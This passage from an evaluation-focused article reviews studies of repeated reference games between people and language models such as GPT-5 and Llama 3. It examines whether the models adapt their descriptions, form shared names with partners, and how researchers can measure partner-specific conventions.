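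Jones and colleagues had a smaller model classify the players' descriptions of the figures. It labelled 68% of those from human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater". It labelled only 5% of those from GPT-5 pairs as analogies, and the rest as geometric descriptions or mixtures of the two. In mixed games, people often proposed a short name and GPT-5 didn't adopt it.

GPT-5 also failed to build on its successes when it described figures to people. A speaker who adapts should keep a description that worked and change one that didn't, so their wording should stay closer to the previous description after a success than after a failure. People showed this pattern with both kinds of partner, and GPT-5 showed it with another copy of itself. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, the similarity did not differ significantly between successes and failures. This comparison is worth making in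 any repeated game because it needs only the transcripts and results. A speaker who never changes their wording can have high overlap between descriptions, but that overlap will be the same after successes and failures.

The second experiment tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem by prompting it to use short analogies and shorten them during the game. There were 39 mixed pairs with this prompt, 39 with the original prompt and 32 human pairs. With the new prompt, mixed pairs wrote messages no longer than those of human pairs, used a similar share of analogies, and changed their wording less after a success than after a failure. But their accuracy and word overlap were still clearly lower than those of human pairs.

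Long messages therefore can't explain the whole gap. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can agree on names for them. If a person sees a dancer where GPT-5 sees a triangle on a square, "the dancer" won't help GPT-5 much. Two copies of GPT-5 share whatever biases they have, which would explain why they did so well together, even with the short style. This last result is less convincing than the others, because the researchers had used games between GPT-5 copies to develop the prompt.

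Another, simpler explanation is that GPT-5 may have been bad at recognising tangrams from human descriptions. The published accuracies combine the two roles, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from GPT-5's performance as a listener.

Tests of later models support this explanation. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) gave eight models descriptions from human games and had them find the pictures. GPT-5.4 played the describer and answered the models' questions from the human descriptions. On tangrams, GPT-5.5 was 40.5 points less accurate than the people in the original games. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6 points less accurate, a difference that was not significant. Both models had the same human descriptions, so the difficulty can't be common to all language models.

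These gaps are approximate because Wang and Rambow kept only human games with high accuracy, which widens the gaps, but used each model's best condition, which narrows them. They also had three models play four rounds. The models improved on some sets of pictures but not consistently, and people remained more accurate overall. The later descriptions came from human pairs who had adapted to each other, so this tests whether a model can follow other people's shorthand. It doesn't show whether a person and a newer model would develop their own.

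In games with invented words, everyone starts from the same small vocabulary, which removes differences in what each player thinks a figure looks like. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared 15 pairs of a person and the language model Llama 3 70B with 15 human pairs. By the fourth round, human-model pairs were right 66% of the time, against 80% for human pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for this 14-point difference is wide, from about 1 to 26 points.

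The mixed pairs' words resembled those of human pairs more than those of Llama pairs. Two copies of Llama playing together often used one word for several meanings, and 62% of their words were unique, compared with 84% for people. Mixed pairs used more distinct and shorter words than Llama pairs. The model therefore seems to have adapted to the person more than the person adapted to the model.

The set-up also put Llama at a disadvantage. Its prompt listed the current words for other groups of shapes but left out the word for the group it had to name or find. The model had to infer that word from similar ones, while a person could remember it. This makes the set-up a poor test of whether a model can keep to an agreement, though it is a good test of whether a language has a regular structure.

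The same restriction may have kept Llama pairs from improving. In the earlier simulations, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024, *Searching for Structure*) found that Llama pairs were correct about 70% of the time in the first round and about 75% later, not a significant increase. The pairs' words also became longer, whereas people's words tend to get shorter with use.

### When accuracy falls with practice

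Zeng and colleagues' basket game produced a very different pattern. The same player described the baskets in all four rounds, and the order of the baskets changed each time. The last column shows the average change in accuracy from one round to the next.

| Describer | Matcher | Pairs | First round | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points, not significant |
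| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |

If people's accuracy with GPT-5.2 describing baskets fell evenly from 85%, it was about 39% by the fourth round, roughly 50 points below that of human pairs. An evaluator who stopped after one round would have concluded that GPT-5.2 describes baskets at least as well as people do.

Some of this loss occurred because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round, not because people misunderstood its descriptions. In one game, it described a basket shaped like a cat's head when the target was a bucket with a dark handle. The person understood the message and placed the cat basket, but the pair lost the point.

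An evaluator can separate these mistakes by scoring each choice twice, once against the target and once against the basket that best fits the description. If people choose the basket described but miss the target, the describer has described the wrong basket. With pragmatic drift, people would fail on both scores because they would misread even descriptions that fit the target.

Accuracy fell three times as fast with people as with another copy of GPT-5.2, so wrong order can't be the whole explanation if the model made that mistake equally often with both kinds of partner. GPT-5.2 also kept adding new words when it described baskets to people, even for baskets they had already matched. Some people asked questions at first, then gave up when the answers didn't help. People paired with GPT-5.2 rated how much the collaboration had improved at 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.9 for people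 with a human partner. Human pairs sometimes referred directly to their shared history, as when one person called a difficult basket "the one we worked hard on last time".

Both studies tested pairs of OpenAI models from the same series, but accuracy rose from 56% to 99% with tangrams and fell from 92% to 77% with baskets. The games differed in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

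| | Tangram game | Basket game |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
| Reasoning setting | low | none |
| Roles | alternate every turn | fixed |
| Conversation | one description, then a choice | free chat |
| Feedback | after every choice | between rounds |
| Task | choose one of 10 figures | put 12 of 16 baskets in order |

Immediate feedback shows both players which description worked. In the basket game, human players saw feedback only after placing all 12 baskets, which makes it harder to connect a mistake with a particular phrase. Alternating roles could help too, because a player who has just understood a description can reuse it when it is their turn to describe. The basket game also requires more record-keeping, since players have to track the order of the baskets through a long conversation.

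How much a pair can improve also depends on its starting score. Two copies of GPT-5 got 44% of the tangrams wrong at first, so they had a lot to gain from working out better descriptions. Two copies of GPT-5.2 got nearly all the baskets right from the start, so they could hardly improve.

The best evidence concerns reasoning. Zeng and colleagues ran a few more games between copies of GPT-5.2:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
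|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, original prompt | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| No reasoning, simpler prompt | 100% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that more reasoning did not lead to common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But pairs that start at 92% or 100% have almost no room to rise. Accuracy without reasoning fell to about 75% under both prompts, while pairs with any amount of reasoning finished at 92% or better. This suggests that much of the decline came from running the model without reasoning, though it needs a larger test because each new setting had at most two games, and a single basket changes accuracy in one game by 8 percentage points.

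Wang and Rambow found a similar benefit for a newer model. When GPT-5.4 could ask questions about the tangrams, medium reasoning raised its accuracy from 52% to 61%. When it had to choose without asking, reasoning made almost no difference. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model use a conversation rather than recognise a shape.

It may not be enough for weaker models or for two different ones. *TRACE* reports that none of the five models Zhao and Conwell tested formed conventions comparable to people's when paired with itself. In the basket game, accuracy fell from 92% to 50% over four rounds when GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions and Gemini 3 Pro was the matcher. When Claude Opus 4.5 matched from GPT-5.2's descriptions, accuracy was only 25% in the first round. These results again come from one or two games.

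The explanations are easy to test in games between agents, which need no human participants. An evaluator could keep the pictures and model fixed and vary feedback, roles and reasoning one at a time. The settings that change the results are the ones to try with people.

### Training a speaker to adapt

Vaduguru and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model than GPT-5, to agree on short names with a partner, which GPT-5's training didn't reward. They did this in simulated games with four pictures, each of which is the target five times. Each time, the speaker writes four descriptions, and a listener model guesses the target from each one. Training then makes the speaker more likely to write the shortest description that led to a correct guess, and less likely to write any that were longer or failed.

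Suppose the speaker writes descriptions of twelve, seven, four and two words, and the listener succeeds with all except the shortest. The program ranks the four-word description above each of the other three. It never compares a description with those from earlier rounds, so it gives the speaker no direct signal to shorten or reuse them. But the listener also remembers the game, so a name that would be too vague in the first round can work in the fourth, and the program then ranks it highest as the shortest description that succeeds.

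The trained speaker then played with people who had not taken part in its training. With photographs, its descriptions became 41% shorter over the game, while people's accuracy rose by about 15%. With tangrams, descriptions became 29% shorter and accuracy rose by 27%.

The reward had to include both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate than the one trained for both, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. When a speaker was trained only to be brief, a machine listener's accuracy on photographs was close to chance. By the last repetition, people responded faster to the speaker trained for both than to the one trained for success alone. This comparison is better evidence than a speed-up over the game, because people get faster with any speaker as they become familiar with the pictures.

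With training, messages therefore became shorter and people understood them increasingly well, which the humanlike prompt for GPT-5 did not achieve. But the task was easier, with four pictures instead of ten. The model also only had to speak, so a model trained this way may still fail to understand the short names that people invent.

Adaptation also varied between people in the human-human games. Vaduguru and colleagues sorted the speakers by how many new words they used in the last two blocks. After exclusions, 21 of the 30 speakers describing photographs had settled on stable wording, as had 6 of the 12 describing tangrams. Listeners took longer to respond to the speakers who kept changing their descriptions, as they did with the models that didn't adapt.

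The average human speaker is therefore a mixture of two groups, and an agent could match that average without resembling either. The fair ceiling for an ordinary partner includes all the human speakers. The stable speakers can provide a second, higher ceiling, but they were grouped by how they did in the final rounds. Neither ceiling would be precise, because each group has only six tangram games. The comparison with the model is also inexact, because its listeners played two games and knew that their partners were robots, while listeners with human speakers played one.

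### Agreement with a partner, or just the same words

Repeated wording doesn't prove that two partners have agreed on anything. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a language model may repeat earlier phrases just because they are still in its input. Vaduguru and colleagues saw an extreme case while setting up their tangram games. When their speakers always chose the most probable words, all of them, including the base model that had not yet trained in games, repeated the same description each time a figure came up, so word overlap would have been perfect without any adaptation.

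The wording may also be what any speaker would choose. If every copy of a model calls a figure "a triangle on top of a square", two copies will use the same words whether or not they have played together. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with pseudo-pairs, which combine messages from two players who described the same figures in different games, but never to each other.

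The method works like this:

1. Take a round from one real pair, for example the fourth round, in which the target was a figure that the pair calls "the batman".
2. Find a round from another real pair with the same target, at about the same point in the game. If possible, the two rounds should also have a similar number of messages and the same result.
3. Combine the two rounds into one artificial round, and repeat this for as many rounds as the two games allow.
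4. Measure how often the players use the same words, in the real pairs and in the pseudo-pairs.

The pseudo-pairs show how much overlap comes from the figures, the task and the players' usual vocabulary. Only the additional overlap in real pairs can come from their shared history:

partner-specific overlap = overlap in real pairs − overlap in pseudo-pairs

The study used 42 human pairs from an existing collection of spoken tangram games and 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies that played a typed version. It compared these real pairs with pseudo-pairs, which combined players who had not played together. In real human pairs, about one message in five contained an expression that both partners used. This was rare in human pseudo-pairs, and the odds were nearly seven times higher in real pairs. For GPT-5, the average share of messages with a shared expression was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-pairs.

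This shows that GPT-5's overlap was not evidence of a private agreement, but it doesn't rule one out. A message counted if it contained a single shared expression, and GPT-5's messages averaged 59 words or word pieces, compared with 7 for people. If each word had a 5% chance of belonging to a shared expression, independently of the others, a 7-word message would have a 30% chance of containing at least one, and a 59-word message a 95% chance. With pseudo-pairs already at 98%, real pairs had little room to score higher. A measure of how much shared wording the players produced, rather than whether they produced any, showed a small difference for GPT-5 in the middle of the games. The proportion of reused words would be better for comparing players whose messages differ so much in length.

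Message length gives clearer evidence that GPT-5 didn't adapt. Between the first and second time a figure was the target, people shortened their descriptions by 47%, from 29 words to 15, while GPT-5 shortened its descriptions by 4%, from 72 words to 69. The GPT-5 games were shorter overall, but that doesn't affect this comparison because it uses only the first two descriptions.

The rule for ending games may explain why GPT-5 pairs failed more often in later rounds, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the pairs couldn't use their shared history. Each game stopped as soon as a player revealed one of the hidden labels on the figures. There were 45 unsuccessful rounds in 45 games, as we would expect if each game's only failure was the one that ended it. Failures would then come late whatever the players remembered.

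The finding that GPT-5 pairs don't form agreements seems to conflict with the tangram game of Jones and colleagues, where GPT-5 pairs improved a lot. The difference may be due to how well the pairs did at the start. In the games that Wang and colleagues ran, GPT-5 used its high reasoning setting and nearly always succeeded from the first round, so its usual descriptions were good enough. In the tangram game, the pairs failed almost half the time at first and had to find a better way to refer to the tangrams. They may have settled on private names or just given clearer descriptions, and pseudo-pairs made from those games would help to tell which.

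An evaluator can test this more directly by replaying messages from the last round to new listeners and measuring their accuracy instead of counting words. The new listeners should already have played the same number of rounds with someone else, so that they know the pictures as well as the original listener but don't know this speaker's names for them. Zeng and colleagues mention a similar 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, in which people who only overheard a conversation matched fewer objects correctly than the person taking part in it.

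Suppose the original partners get 93% right with the last-round messages and new listeners get 70%. About 23 points depend on the partners' shared history. If the new listeners also get 93%, the speaker has learned to describe the pictures clearly. For a mixed pair, the evaluator can replay the agent's messages to people and the person's messages to other copies of the agent to see who is relying on the shared history.
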